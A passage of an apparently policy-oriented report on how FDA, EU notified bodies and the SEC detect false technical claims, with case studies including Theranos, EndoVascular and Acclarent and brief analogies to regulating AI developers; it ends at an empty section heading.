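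The FDA audits the clinical data and may inspect the factory. It generally sends the first device of a kind to a panel of outside experts, who must meet in public. According to the FDA's *PMA Review Process*, the agency can deny approval if an application contains a false statement of material fact, or if the company does not let officials inspect the factory and copy and verify the relevant records. The FDA can also use information from other sources. After the FDA approves a device, the manufacturer must keep reporting harm and may have to run a further study.

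This is much closer to verification than 510(k) review is, but the FDA does not repeat the trial. Its inspectors compare the company's data with original records at some trial sites, so they could miss an invented patient at a hospital they did not visit.

### Signatures, site visits and malfunction reports

Every 510(k) submission includes a signed statement about its truthfulness. In the FDA's *Premarket Notification Truthful And Accurate Statement*, the signer states that they believe all the data are "truthful and accurate and that no material fact has been omitted". An older version of the FDA's form requires a responsible person at the firm to sign, so a hired consultant cannot.

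The signed statement is false if the signer knew that the company had invented a result or left out a bad one. It can still be true if the company reports that its software finds 99% of tumours and the figure came from mislabelled scans, because the form refers only to what the signer believed. Unlike California's good-faith exception, the form does not require that belief to be reasonable, so an executive who asks few questions can sign it more easily. The eCFR is stricter about Class III devices that still use the 510(k) route, and requires the submitter to certify a reasonable search for information about the device and similar ones.

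The FDA sends inspectors to clinical trial sites, laboratories and the companies that sponsor research to check the data behind an application. It typically does this for every original premarket approval application but not ordinarily for a 510(k), according to FDA's *The Review and Inspection of Premarket Approval Applications* (2008). It may choose a site because the site enrolled many patients, has broken rules before or reported side effects. Inspectors generally announce the visit so that the right staff and records are available, but this also gives a dishonest site time to prepare. If they find a pattern of wrongful acts that casts doubt on the data, the FDA can stop reviewing the company's affected applications and require audits.

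The FDA makes few of these visits. For the 2024 fiscal year, its *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* lists 133 research inspections for the device centre, including 89 inspections of investigators who ran trials. The centre handled 21,780 submissions of all kinds in 2025, according to *CDRH Annual Report 2025*. Across the whole FDA, drugs included, 15 of the 609 inspections of investigators in 2024 (2.5%) received the most serious classification. This rate is a poor estimate of how often trial data are false, because the FDA picks some sites on suspicion and inspectors can miss problems.

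Factory inspections are also infrequent. The FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* counts 29,178 registered device establishments in the 2025 fiscal year, and 3,732 quality inspections of drug and device establishments combined. Even if every inspection had been at a different device establishment, about seven in eight would not have been inspected. Inspectors mainly check whether a factory makes its products consistently. But a company with a 510(k) must keep its design records ready for them, so they could find that a test in the submission does not match the records.

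After a device goes on sale, the manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they recurred, generally within 30 days. The FDA keeps these reports in a public database, along with voluntary ones from doctors and others. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that manufacturers can file grouped summaries for some malfunctions. Reports can reveal an honest error that every earlier check missed, but only if someone notices it. When software overlooks a tumour, the doctor may not find out for years, and may never connect the late diagnosis to the software.

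### Private certifiers in Europe

The European Union leaves most of this work to notified bodies, private organisations that national authorities designate to certify devices. Manufacturers can certify most of the lowest-risk devices themselves. For a riskier device, the manufacturer chooses a notified body and pays it to review the technical documents and audit the company's quality system. If satisfied, the notified body issues a certificate that allows the manufacturer to sell the device throughout the EU. The notified body must then audit the manufacturer at least once a year and make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. These rules require more inspection than most devices with 510(k) clearance receive.

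A notified body that refuses too many certificates may lose customers, and reporters have applied undercover to test how strict these bodies are. For some of the riskiest devices, a panel of independent experts reviews the notified body's assessment. *How to Make Medical Device Registry Data Fit for Purpose* reports that the panels disagreed with the notified bodies in most cases. This could mean that the notified bodies were lenient, but experts can also disagree in good faith when evidence is thin, and the panels review only novel and high-risk devices.

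Proposed changes to EU law would let manufacturers of high-risk devices rely more on data from similar products, bringing Europe closer to the American 510(k). According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, companies would also be freer to show safety without clinical data, for example through computer simulation. The paper calls this useful for some AI devices but questions whether the evidence would be strong enough to protect patients from the riskier ones.

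### What happened to the devices afterwards

Researchers have tried to judge these systems by counting recalls, in which a company corrects or removes a device that is defective or breaks the law. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) searched the FDA's recall database for 950 AI devices the agency had cleared. They used the FDA's public summaries to see whether each manufacturer had reported any clinical validation, on existing patient data or in a new trial.

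Sixty devices, or 6.3%, had 182 recalls, most of them over errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. After adjusting for the type of manufacturer, the period of clearance and the medical specialty, Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, and the researchers suggest that investor pressure to launch quickly may be one reason.

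These results fit the idea that weak evidence lets faults through. But a manufacturer might have validated its device even if the public summary doesn't mention it. The US health department also told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the numbers.

Ren and colleagues found a weaker link. They followed 903 AI devices until August 2024, by which time companies had recalled 43. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for devices with one. Other differences between the devices may explain part of that gap. For example, products that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone. After adjusting for such features, the researchers estimated that a typical radiology device with no reported problems had a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges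 of uncertainty overlapped almost entirely. Lee and colleagues found a difference in the same direction, but 43 recalled devices are too few to establish the size of the effect.

The link between recalls and predicates looks stronger. FDA rules let a company cite a predicate that has had a Class I recall, the most serious kind, which indicates a high probability of death or harm to health. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined 156 devices with Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. It identified predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those devices had relied on a predicate with its own Class I recall. Compared with matched devices, devices cleared on such predicates had 6.4 times the risk of a later Class I recall.

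*Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023) covers a much larger group, the 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared through 510(k) between 2003 and 2018. Companies recalled 11.4% of them. If a device's predicates had three or more ongoing recalls, its probability of recall was 9.3 percentage points higher. Fewer than 1% of devices had such predicates, so these devices account for a tiny share of all recalls. Flaws may have passed from the predicates to the new devices, or some types of device may be harder to make safe. Draft guidance from the FDA recommends four practices for choosing a predicate but does not change the legal standard.

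### Why recalls are a poor count of false claims

Recall rates are probably a poor measure of how well the FDA checked a device. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) found that, among 28,556 devices, those with premarket approval had 2.7 times the recall rate of those cleared through 510(k), and 7.3 times the rate of high-risk recalls. Most recalled devices had come through 510(k), as most devices do. The stricter review for premarket approval probably did not make devices more dangerous. Devices that need it are riskier to begin with, and doctors and regulators may watch them more closely.

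A sound trial can also end before a device's problems appear. *Premarket Clinical Evidence Strength and Recalls of High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) covers 193 devices that received premarket approval between 2014 and 2023. About 35% had serious recalls, according to *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026). The median recall came 2.6 years after approval, but the main trials had followed patients for a median of six to nine months. Few features of the devices or their trials predicted a serious recall.

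A recall is evidence that a device had a problem, but not of what the company knew when it applied. The fault may have arisen later, in the factory. The manufacturers themselves stated the causes of the recalls in the data that Lee and colleagues used. A device with no recalls might work as promised, or its failures might be hard to notice. A regulator can use recall records to help decide which devices to investigate, but not to determine how many applications were false.

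### Approving changes in advance

A company that changes its device needs a new 510(k) if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The company makes that judgement itself, and the FDA recommends that it record its reasons. This process works badly for AI software, which a manufacturer might retrain every few months. The manufacturer would have to either file constantly or repeatedly decide, without review, that the latest version did not need a new 510(k).

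Since 2022, American law has offered an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If it accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission. The FDA finalised guidance on the plans at the end of 2024. TechTarget's *Public companies linked to 92% of AI medical device recalls* describes the guidance as non-binding and intended to simplify the approval of AI devices.

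A hypothetical plan for the tumour software might allow the company to retrain it on images from new brands of scanner. Before releasing a new version, the company would have to show that the new version finds at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed set of 2,000 scans, with no more false alarms than before. If the company wanted the software to look for tumours in a different organ, it would need a new submission.

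Because the FDA has agreed to the test beforehand, the company cannot switch to an easier one after seeing a bad result. But the FDA does not review each new result before release, so it still relies on the company to run the test and report the result honestly. Reusing the test can also make it less reliable. If the company tries 20 versions on the same scans and releases the one with the best score, that score will probably overstate how well the software works on new patients.

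Such plans suit changes that a company can describe in advance, like an update to a filter that blocks harmful requests to an AI model. But a new round of training can give a frontier model abilities that its developer did not predict, and the plan would not cover those.

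## How did false claims about medical devices come to light?

A company can deceive the FDA by submitting false data before a device goes on sale or by hiding reportable failures afterwards. A few people have skipped the agency and forged its clearance letters. Theranos has the fullest public record of these cases, although its executives went to prison for deceiving investors and patients, not regulators.

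### Theranos and its one cleared test

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 to run blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip instead of a tube drawn from a vein. Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani joined in 2009 and later became its president. In autumn 2013 the company began testing patients in Walgreens pharmacies. According to *USA v. Holmes* (Nguyen, 2025), the appeals court opinion that upheld both executives' convictions, Theranos developed 300 tests for small samples, but only twelve ever ran on its own analyser, the Edison. Others ran on other manufacturers' machines, some of which Theranos had modified.

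Theranos could sell these tests without FDA clearance because it ran them in its own laboratory, and the FDA generally did not review such tests at the time. Theranos did submit one test, which detects antibodies to a herpes virus, through the 510(k) route, according to the FDA's *Theranos Herpes Simplex Virus-1 IgG Assay*. The agency cleared it in July 2015, along with the hardware, software and blood-drawing equipment that went with it.

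Holmes used the FDA's clearance to vouch for the whole system, and said she knew of no "higher bar" than the FDA. In Fortune, Parloff (2015) called the clearance a "strong endorsement of the integrity of its methods". When the FDA then allowed clinics to run the herpes test outside traditional laboratories, Theranos presented that as a significant step in decentralising its testing services. In a letter that September, Theranos (2015) said the FDA had cleared its system, including the blood-collection vials. But the FDA had examined one test for one virus, which is weak evidence about the company's other tests.

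Before a laboratory tests patients' blood, it runs a sample with a known concentration to check that the machine gives the right answer. Erika Cheung, who joined Theranos's laboratory straight from college, ran these checks on the company's Edison machine and testified that about one in four failed. Theranos did not test patients on a machine that had just failed, but Cheung reasoned that with so many failures she could not trust the passes either. Two laboratory directors, Adam Rosendorff and Mark Pandori, also came to doubt the results.

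Federal rules also require laboratories to take proficiency tests, which are meant to be a neutral measure of quality. Pandori testified that Theranos ran these tests on other manufacturers' machines while it ran patients' samples on its own. A good score was therefore evidence of the quality of the other manufacturers' machines. An AI developer could similarly submit test results from one version of a model and release another.

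Theranos's claims to investors were even further from the truth. Holmes and Balwani led them to believe that the company ran all its tests on its own devices. In demonstrations for important visitors, a Theranos machine appeared to be testing the visitor's blood but was running an empty program, while staff secretly ran some of the samples on other companies' machines. Holmes put the logos of Pfizer and two other drug companies on reports that praised the technology, and falsely told Walgreens that those companies had independently validated it. One investor testified that Holmes and Balwani had told him Theranos had earned $200 million from the Defense Department. The company's controller testified that it had no revenue in 2012 or 2013.

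Employees were the first to know about the problems, and they raised them with Holmes and Balwani, who dismissed their concerns or blamed something other than the device. A state inspection in 2013 did not help, because the inspector did not see the room that held the Edisons, according to the journalist John Carreyrou's book *Bad Blood* (2018). In September 2015, Cheung complained to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees laboratories. The next month, Carreyrou exposed the problems in the Wall Street Journal with help from former employees.

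FDA inspectors visited two Theranos sites between late August and mid-September 2015 and listed 14 problems, according to the regulatory affairs society RAPS. Theranos had treated its collection vial as a low-risk device that needed no submission, but the FDA considered it a Class II device. The inspectors also found that the company had been shipping uncleared vials between states, keeping poor records and mishandling complaints, according to Fortune (2015).

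The FDA's *Inspectional Observations* (2015) lists what inspectors found at Theranos's Palo Alto site. Theranos had not validated its design under real or simulated conditions of use. It had relied on a hazard analysis in early 2014, but nobody reviewed and approved it until 26 August 2015, the day after the inspection began. Theranos reported that it had corrected all five problems, but the inspectors noted for each one that they had not verified the correction.

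These were mostly failings in how Theranos had designed and documented its devices, and they did not show whether patients' results were right. CMS came closer to showing this in late 2015, when an unannounced inspection found quality control failures, on both the Edison and the modified machines, that put patients in "immediate jeopardy". Theranos then hired a new laboratory director, Kingshuk Das, who helped it reanalyse its quality control data from 2014 and 2015. Das told Holmes that the machines "apparently were not performing from the very beginning", and the company voided every patient result from the Edison. Theranos had held the data that discredited the machine for up to two years, so an inspector who asked for them in 2014 might have reached the same conclusion.

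CMS acted first, announcing in July 2016 that it would revoke the laboratory's certificate, fine the company and bar Holmes from owning or running a laboratory for two years. In March 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, accused her of raising more than $700 million through fraud. She settled without admitting or denying the accusation, paid $500,000, gave up voting control of the company and accepted a ten-year ban on serving as an officer or director of a public company.

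Federal prosecutors charged Holmes and Balwani with wire fraud (fraud by electronic communication) against investors and patients. No charge accused them of lying to a regulator. In a trial that began in late 2021, a jury convicted Holmes on four counts that concerned investors, acquitted her on the four that concerned patients and could not agree on three more. A separate jury convicted Balwani on all twelve counts, including those about patients. The judge sentenced Holmes to 135 months in prison and Balwani to 155, and ordered them to repay $452 million. One patient testified that Theranos told her she had HIV and that two later tests showed she did not, so Holmes's acquittal on the patient counts does not mean that patients got accurate results.

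The convictions have survived every appeal so far. The same court upheld them again in December 2025 in an amended opinion (Nguyen (2025), *Order and Amended Opinion*), and the Supreme Court has declined to hear Balwani's case, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*. Holmes has asked for a shorter sentence, and Good Morning America reported in January 2026 that the request was pending. She is due to move to a halfway house in August 2027 (ABC News (2026), *Elizabeth Holmes scheduled to move to halfway house in August 2027*).

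### Companies that hid malfunctions

EndoVascular Technologies made the Ancure system, an implant that treats a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery. The FDA approved the device, but after it went on sale the company broke the law by failing to file 2,628 reports of malfunctions, serious injuries and deaths, according to the FDA's *Office of Criminal Investigation 2003*. The unreported incidents included 12 deaths and 57 emergencies in which the doctor had to switch to more invasive surgery. The company had sold 7,632 devices, so it withheld about one report for every three sold.

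A routine FDA inspection nearly uncovered EndoVascular's deception. The inspector asked for every complaint of a malfunction but relied on the company to choose the records, and it handed over an incomplete and misleading list. Two anonymous letters to the FDA and an inquiry from Senator Edward Kennedy's office later exposed the deception. The letter writers may have been employees, since few others could have known what the company was not reporting. After a three-year investigation, prosecutors charged EndoVascular with ten felonies, including one for making false statements to the FDA, and in June 2003 the company was ordered to pay $92.4 million.

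The same FDA page describes a smaller case from that year. Dentsply, the world's largest maker of dental devices, sold a cement from 1994 until about 2000. Dentists complained that patients who received it suffered fractured teeth and roots, but the company reported none of these injuries. The case began with a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which lets a private citizen sue for fraud on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. Dentsply settled for $600,000.

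Magellan Diagnostics made machines that measure lead in blood, often in children. According to the Justice Department, the company learned in 2013 that one of the machines could give falsely low results, but put it on sale without telling customers or the FDA. The FDA did not warn the public until May 2017, when it advised against using Magellan's tests on blood drawn from a vein. In 2024 the company agreed to plead guilty and pay $42 million. The department said the fault might have affected tens of thousands of children and other patients. A falsely low result is unlikely to prompt a complaint, because a child with lead poisoning may have no obvious symptoms and the result gives the parents no reason to worry.

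ExThera Medical also withheld reports about its device, which filters the blood of cancer patients. The company agreed to pay $750,000 over charges that it withheld the reports to mislead the FDA, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Medical Device Companies Need to Know About DOJ Enforcement* (2026). Its deferred prosecution agreement suspends the charges for three years while it cooperates and reforms. A former executive pleaded guilty to a felony after allegedly concealing events that included two patients' deaths. The article, by lawyers at Latham & Watkins, does not explain how investigators learned of the deaths.

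Reports of harm helped expose a fault in duodenoscopes, flexible tubes with a camera that doctors pass into the small intestine and clean between patients. *Lessons from Recent Medical Device Criminal Resolutions* (Bragg, Florence and Reese, 2020) describes how a Dutch hospital told a subsidiary of the manufacturer, Olympus, in 2012 that about 22 patients had caught drug-resistant bacteria after procedures with the same scope. An outside expert examined the scope and found cracks and crevices that were hard to clean. Olympus had reported the infections to the FDA but did not update its report with the expert's findings in time.

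The FDA began investigating in autumn 2013, after it received reports of infections from such scopes. It eventually found that the scopes could infect patients even when hospitals followed the manufacturers' cleaning instructions. The instructions were wrong, and even completely honest paperwork would not have revealed the error. The infection reports revealed it, but slowly. A Senate committee concluded in 2016 that the FDA had not recognised how common the infections were, because its reporting system was inadequate.

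Olympus paid $85 million in 2018, and another manufacturer, Pentax, agreed to pay $43 million in 2020. In both cases, prosecutors attributed the late reports to staff who did not understand the rules, not to deceit. But Pentax also deliberately shipped scopes with old cleaning instructions for 18 months, because it feared that the longer procedure in the new ones would drive customers away. Pentax itself disclosed this to the FDA.

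### A dummy implant and forged clearance letters

Stimwave sold an implant that treats chronic pain with electrical pulses. One component, the receiver, was too long for some patients. The Justice Department said that the chief executive, Laura Perryman, had the company make a shorter, nonfunctional version entirely out of plastic, and that the company told doctors it worked. The dummy part let doctors keep billing insurers for implanting a complete device. A jury convicted Perryman of healthcare fraud in March 2024, and the judge sentenced her to six years in prison. Stimwave agreed to pay $10 million. A simple electrical test would have exposed the dummy, but surgeons do not normally test a part before implanting it.

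Peter Stoll was responsible for getting 510(k) clearance for a Pennsylvania manufacturer's surgical drill and its container for sterilising instruments. According to the Justice Department's *Former Employee of Medical Device Manufacturer Sentenced for Forging Two FDA Letters*, he never submitted anything, and in 2017 he wrote two fake clearance letters on FDA letterhead, at least one with an official's forged digital signature. The company then sold tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the two devices. Stoll pleaded guilty to a felony and was sentenced to 12 months in prison in 2024. The Bloomberg Law article describes a case with matching details, in which the manufacturer Aesculap accepted a non-prosecution agreement after a former employee forged approval documents for two devices.

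An earlier forger, James Fallon of Derma Genesis, used a fake clearance letter in 1998 to sell a skin-treatment machine to doctors. The FDA's device centre reported the letter to the agency's criminal investigators. A jury convicted Fallon in 2003, and he got a year and a day in prison.

Forgery of this kind is the easiest deception to check because the FDA publishes its clearances. A colleague or a hospital could have searched them for the drill and found no entry. But Stoll handled the submissions, and his colleagues apparently had no reason to doubt a letter that looked official.

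### Acclarent and the limits of prosecution

A company can also mislead a regulator about what it plans to do with a product. In September 2006, Acclarent won 510(k) clearance for the Stratus, a small implant it had described as a spacer that would moisten the sinuses with saline. The trial judge's *Memorandum and Order Denying Motion for Judgment of Acquittal* (Burroughs, 2020) summarised the evidence that Acclarent wanted it to deliver a steroid instead. Eight months before the clearance, executives including William Facteau, who ran the company, had approved a specification with a "key requirement" that the device deliver the steroid Kenalog-40 for up to 14 days. The implant's holes suited the thick steroid, whereas saline ran out within minutes.

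In April 2007 Acclarent asked the FDA to add drug delivery to the Stratus's clearance. The agency refused because a product combining a device with a drug needed a more extensive review. Acclarent launched the Stratus in 2008 anyway and trained its sales staff to promote it for use with the steroid Kenalog-40. From 2009 its trainers demonstrated the device with Coffee-Mate, a creamer that looks like the steroid. Six sales representatives testified that they had never heard of a doctor using the Stratus with saline.

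FDA reviewers knew in 2007 that Acclarent wanted to sell the Stratus for drug delivery, and in late 2010 the company told them that most doctors who used it were already filling it with the steroid. A former sales representative, Melayna Lokosky, brought a False Claims Act suit, which the company settled for $18 million in 2016. Prosecutors indicted Facteau and the head of sales, Patrick Fabian, in April 2015, more than six years after the launch.

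After a 27-day trial, the jury acquitted both men of every felony charge, including conspiracy and wire fraud, and convicted each of ten misdemeanours. The felonies required proof of intent to defraud or mislead, while the misdemeanours required only proof that the company had sold the device for a use the FDA had not cleared. Prosecutors had also argued that the labelling was false and misleading, but the jury did not find this proven.

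Judge Burroughs let the convictions stand but wrote that the legal scheme "needs to be rethought". Doctors may use a device for purposes other than those it was cleared for, and no statute specifically bans companies from promoting those uses, so prosecutors had to base their case on rules about labels and paperwork. Gardner Law's *Court Affirms Criminal Convictions for Device Execs Under the FDCA* reported that the appeals court upheld the convictions and the fines of $1 million and $500,000.

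The fraud was hard to prove partly because the application may not have contained a false sentence. The Stratus could work as a spacer, though several doctors testified that it was useless as one. The convictions of Facteau and Fabian rested on an FDA rule under which a device's intended use depends on what the seller says and does, including its advertising and sales talk. An AI developer could similarly apply for a permit to offer a model as a coding assistant while planning to sell it to biology laboratories. The regulator would then have assessed the wrong use, even if every test result in the application was accurate.

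A company that admits deliberate concealment may still plead guilty only to a misdemeanour. ACell found that some batches of its wound powder contained dangerous levels of bacterial toxins. It removed some of these batches from the market without telling the FDA, told doctors and hospitals that the removal was inventory management, and later passed some of the removed powder on to veterinarians. ACell knew it had to report the removal, because it had reported a similar recall of another product five months earlier. It also admitted promoting the powder for use inside the body after the FDA had warned that this would need premarket approval. It paid a $3 million fine on one misdemeanour count and $12 million to settle civil claims.

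### Copied data from testing laboratories

Many device companies pay outside laboratories to run their safety tests, such as tests of whether a material irritates living tissue. In February 2024 the FDA warned manufacturers that it was receiving more submissions with unreliable data from such laboratories, many of them in China and India. Some of the results were fabricated, and some duplicated results in submissions for other devices.

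A reviewer who reads a single submission would struggle to tell a copied result from a real one. But the FDA receives results from the same kinds of test for thousands of devices. Animals' weights vary naturally, so if studies of two different implants report exactly the same weight for every guinea pig on every day, at least one of the reports is almost certainly false. A reviewer can catch this without visiting the lab if the submissions contain the raw data and someone compares them.

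In September 2024, the FDA sent warning letters to two Chinese laboratories, Mid-Link Technology Testing and an institute at Soochow University. In May 2025, it announced that it would reject all study data from both until they had dealt with the problems. This also penalizes the laboratories' customers, who lose the evidence for their applications. A manufacturer may have bought the data in good faith and been honest when it signed a statement that it believed the data were true.

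### Which checks found the deception

| Case | What was false or hidden | What exposed it | How long it took | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theranos | Accuracy of its analyser, and which machines ran its tests | Employees and a journalist, then inspections | About two years after it began testing patients | 135 and 155 months in prison, $452 million in restitution |
| EndoVascular | 2,628 unfiled reports | Anonymous letters and a senator's inquiry | Three-year investigation | $92.4 million |
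| Magellan | Falsely low lead results | Not clear; the FDA warned the public in 2017 | About four years | Guilty plea, $42 million |
| ExThera | Unfiled reports, including two deaths | Not stated | Not stated | $750,000, an executive's guilty plea |
| Olympus and Pentax | Late reports of infections | Reports of infections from such scopes | A year or more | $85 million and $43 million |
| Stimwave | A dummy component | Not stated | Not stated | Six years in prison for the chief executive, $10 million |
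| Stoll | Two forged clearance letters | Not stated | Forged in 2017, sentenced in 2024 | 12 months in prison |
| Acclarent | The use it had planned for its implant | A sales representative's lawsuit, and its own requests to the FDA | Indictments more than six years after launch | Fines of $1 million and $500,000, and an $18 million settlement |
| Testing laboratories | Fabricated and copied test data | FDA reviewers | Varied | FDA rejects their data |

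Insiders started the Theranos and Acclarent cases, and probably EndoVascular's. They could see what the company had left out, which was hard for outsiders to detect. Carreyrou's reporting on Theranos also depended on insiders. But their warnings alone did not prove the claims false, and Holmes and Balwani dismissed warnings from Theranos's own laboratory directors for two years. The proof came when CMS inspectors examined the laboratory and Das reviewed its data.

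In the inspections that failed, at Theranos in 2013 and at EndoVascular, the company controlled what the inspector saw. CMS, by contrast, arrived unannounced and looked at quality control records the laboratory had kept for its own purposes. Such records are harder to falsify than a list compiled for an inspector, because staff create them day by day, before anyone knows which ones will matter.

Reviewers caught the copied laboratory data because they could compare submissions. They could not have caught Stoll, who never sent them anything, or EndoVascular, whose failures came after approval. Reports of harm exposed the fault in duodenoscopes, though nobody had lied about the cleaning instructions. But EndoVascular's case shows how easily a company can withhold such reports. Prosecutors now also search data for patterns themselves. One Justice Department official has warned companies that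 "your next whistleblower could be your data", according to the Bloomberg Law article.

### Why prosecuted cases are a biased sample

These cases do not show which check catches the most deception. Suppose 100 companies submit false data. Reviewers catch 60 and refuse clearance, and the other 40 companies' devices go on sale. Employees expose five of those companies, and prosecutors bring five cases. Anyone who studied only the prosecutions would conclude that employees catch all the deception, although reviewers had stopped twelve times as many companies. The other 35 would go undetected.

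Prosecutors also prefer cases they can win. A felony conviction usually requires proof of intent, and insiders can provide it through emails and accounts of conversations, so cases with an insider are more likely to reach court. Without such a witness, a company that deceived the FDA may receive only a warning letter or face no action at all.

Public attention matters too. Bragg and colleagues suggest that the government may have prosecuted Olympus and Pentax partly because patients had died and Congress was asking questions. They point out that neither company appeared to have filed its reports late on purpose, yet each paid a far larger criminal fine than ACell, which had deliberately hidden its recall. One of those colleagues, Florence, represents device manufacturers in such cases and so has a reason to portray the government as harsh, but the figures support the comparison. The size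 of a penalty is therefore a poor guide to how dishonest a company was.

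## How do securities regulators catch overstated technical claims?

A company that sells shares in the United States can describe its technology to investors without anyone's approval, but it risks punishment later if it misled them. SEC staff may question the documents the company files, but the agency does not test products or certify that descriptions are true. The SEC relies mainly on Rule 10b-5, which bans false statements of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of securities, along with omissions that make other statements misleading. The rule also covers private companies, so the SEC could use it against Theranos.

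### When an overstatement becomes fraud

A company selling call-centre software might tell investors that its AI handles 95% of customer calls without human help, when the true figure is 20% and contractors abroad answer the rest.

The false figure matters legally only if it is material. Velikodny (2026) explains in *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets* that courts ask whether a reasonable investor would probably see the truth as significantly changing the total mix of available information. If the software is the company's main product, a true figure of 20% instead of the claimed 95% easily meets that test, but a true figure of 94.6% probably would not. For uncertain events, courts consider both how likely the event is and how much it would matter. A 10% chance of losing a customer that supplies half the company's revenue may be material, while the same chance of losing a tiny customer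 probably is not.

Rule 10b-5 also requires that the speaker knew the statement was misleading or was reckless, which means ignoring a danger so obvious that they must have been aware of it. A chief executive who published 95% after seeing the 20% figure on an internal dashboard knew the claim was misleading, while one who published it after engineers warned that nobody had measured the rate was probably reckless. If an analyst misread a spreadsheet and everyone believed the result, the company was at most negligent. The SEC can still bring a case for negligence under section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act if the company obtained money by selling securities with the false statement.

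If a company said only that its AI was "transforming customer service", courts would probably dismiss the phrase as puffery, promotional talk too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. But some claims that sound vague are specific enough to check. *The Rising Tide of AI-Washing Cases in Securities Fraud Litigation* (Christie and Manningham, 2026) describes a suit against Upstart, which uses AI to assess borrowers. The court let investors sue over the claim that Upstart's model had a "significant advantage" over traditional credit scores, partly because they alleged that the model lacked this "verifiable" advantage. The court had not yet decided whether the claim was false. Christie and Manningham's firm represents investors in such suits.

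Forecasts are harder to sue over than claims about the present. Suppose the company had said, "Our AI will handle 95% of calls by next year." Under *§ 78u–5* of the U.S. Code, investors who sue over such a forecast lose if the company labelled it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. They also lose if they cannot prove that the speaker actually knew it was false; proving recklessness is not enough.

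This protection applies only in private lawsuits, so the SEC can still act on a baseless forecast. According to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), a start-up raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 people while projecting revenue of up to $250 million by 2024. Its marketplace for AI models was in testing until 2022 and never became commercially viable. The SEC alleged only negligence, and the founder agreed to pay a $50,000 penalty and return $50,000 plus interest, without admitting the allegations.

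The protection also excludes initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public. According to Rose's *SPAC Mergers, IPOs, and the PSLRA's Safe Harbor*, companies that go public this way do not publish projections because the liability risk is too great. Other companies went public by merging with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), a listed shell that exists to buy a private business, and published projections freely. The SEC removed the protection for SPACs in 2024. Presto, Nikola and iLearningEngines, all discussed below, went public through SPACs.

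### Signatures, staff questions and tips

After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to sign each annual and quarterly report. They certify that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood or misleading omission, and that they have evaluated the company's disclosure controls, the procedures that bring important information to the people who write the report. They also sign a separate certification, mainly about the company's finances, and an executive who wilfully signs a false one faces up to 20 years in prison.

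These executives must vouch for the process that informed them, unlike the people who sign the FDA's truthfulness statement, so they gain less from not asking questions. A regulator doesn't need to understand the technology to discover that a company has no such process. The SEC found that nobody at Presto was formally responsible for the accuracy of the company's filings, and charged this as a separate violation. However, the certification covers periodic reports, not every press release or product demonstration.

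SEC staff also read filings and send companies letters with questions. The agency later publishes most of these letters, along with the replies. Velikodny reports that in 2023 staff asked several financial firms what their "proprietary AI trading models" actually did. Staff might ask the call-centre company what "without human help" means. The answer could expose a misleading definition, but a company willing to lie in its filing could also lie in its reply.

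The SEC can examine investment advisers' records and question their staff even when it doesn't suspect wrongdoing. It doesn't routinely inspect ordinary technology companies, so it usually needs someone to alert it.

An insider may report an overstated claim for money. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) sets out rules under which a whistleblower can receive 10% to 30% of what the government collects if the sanctions exceed $1 million. The agency awarded more than $60 million to 48 people that fiscal year. But many AI cases are too small to qualify. The penalties against Delphia, Presto and GenesisAI were all below the threshold, so those cases alone would have earned an informant nothing. Informants can also go unpaid in large cases if the company has no money left. In one 2025 case, a whistleblower's information saved the staff considerable time, but the SEC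 had collected nothing.

Paying for tips also attracts bad ones. The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in the 2025 fiscal year, and two people sent some 12,000 of them. Awards have since become scarcer. The agency denied all 24 award claims in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*, published by the advocacy site Whistleblowers Blog.

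Investors who lost money can sue without waiting for the government. Shareholders filed seven AI-related class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025, according to figures cited in *The First Real Test*, a survey of such cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (Shah, Riper and Nasta, 2026) found three themes in these suits: exaggerated claims about AI, undisclosed risks or limitations, and algorithms that failed. But investors who allege fraud must give detailed facts that point to intent before they can demand a company's internal documents, so they often have to get those facts from former employees, journalists or a government investigation.

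Short sellers can also profit from exposing a false claim. They borrow shares, sell them and hope to buy them back at a lower price, so a report that lowers the price makes them money. These profits pay for investigations that nobody else would fund, but they also give short sellers a reason to exaggerate. Short sellers can rarely bet against a private company, which has no publicly traded shares to borrow.

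### The main cases

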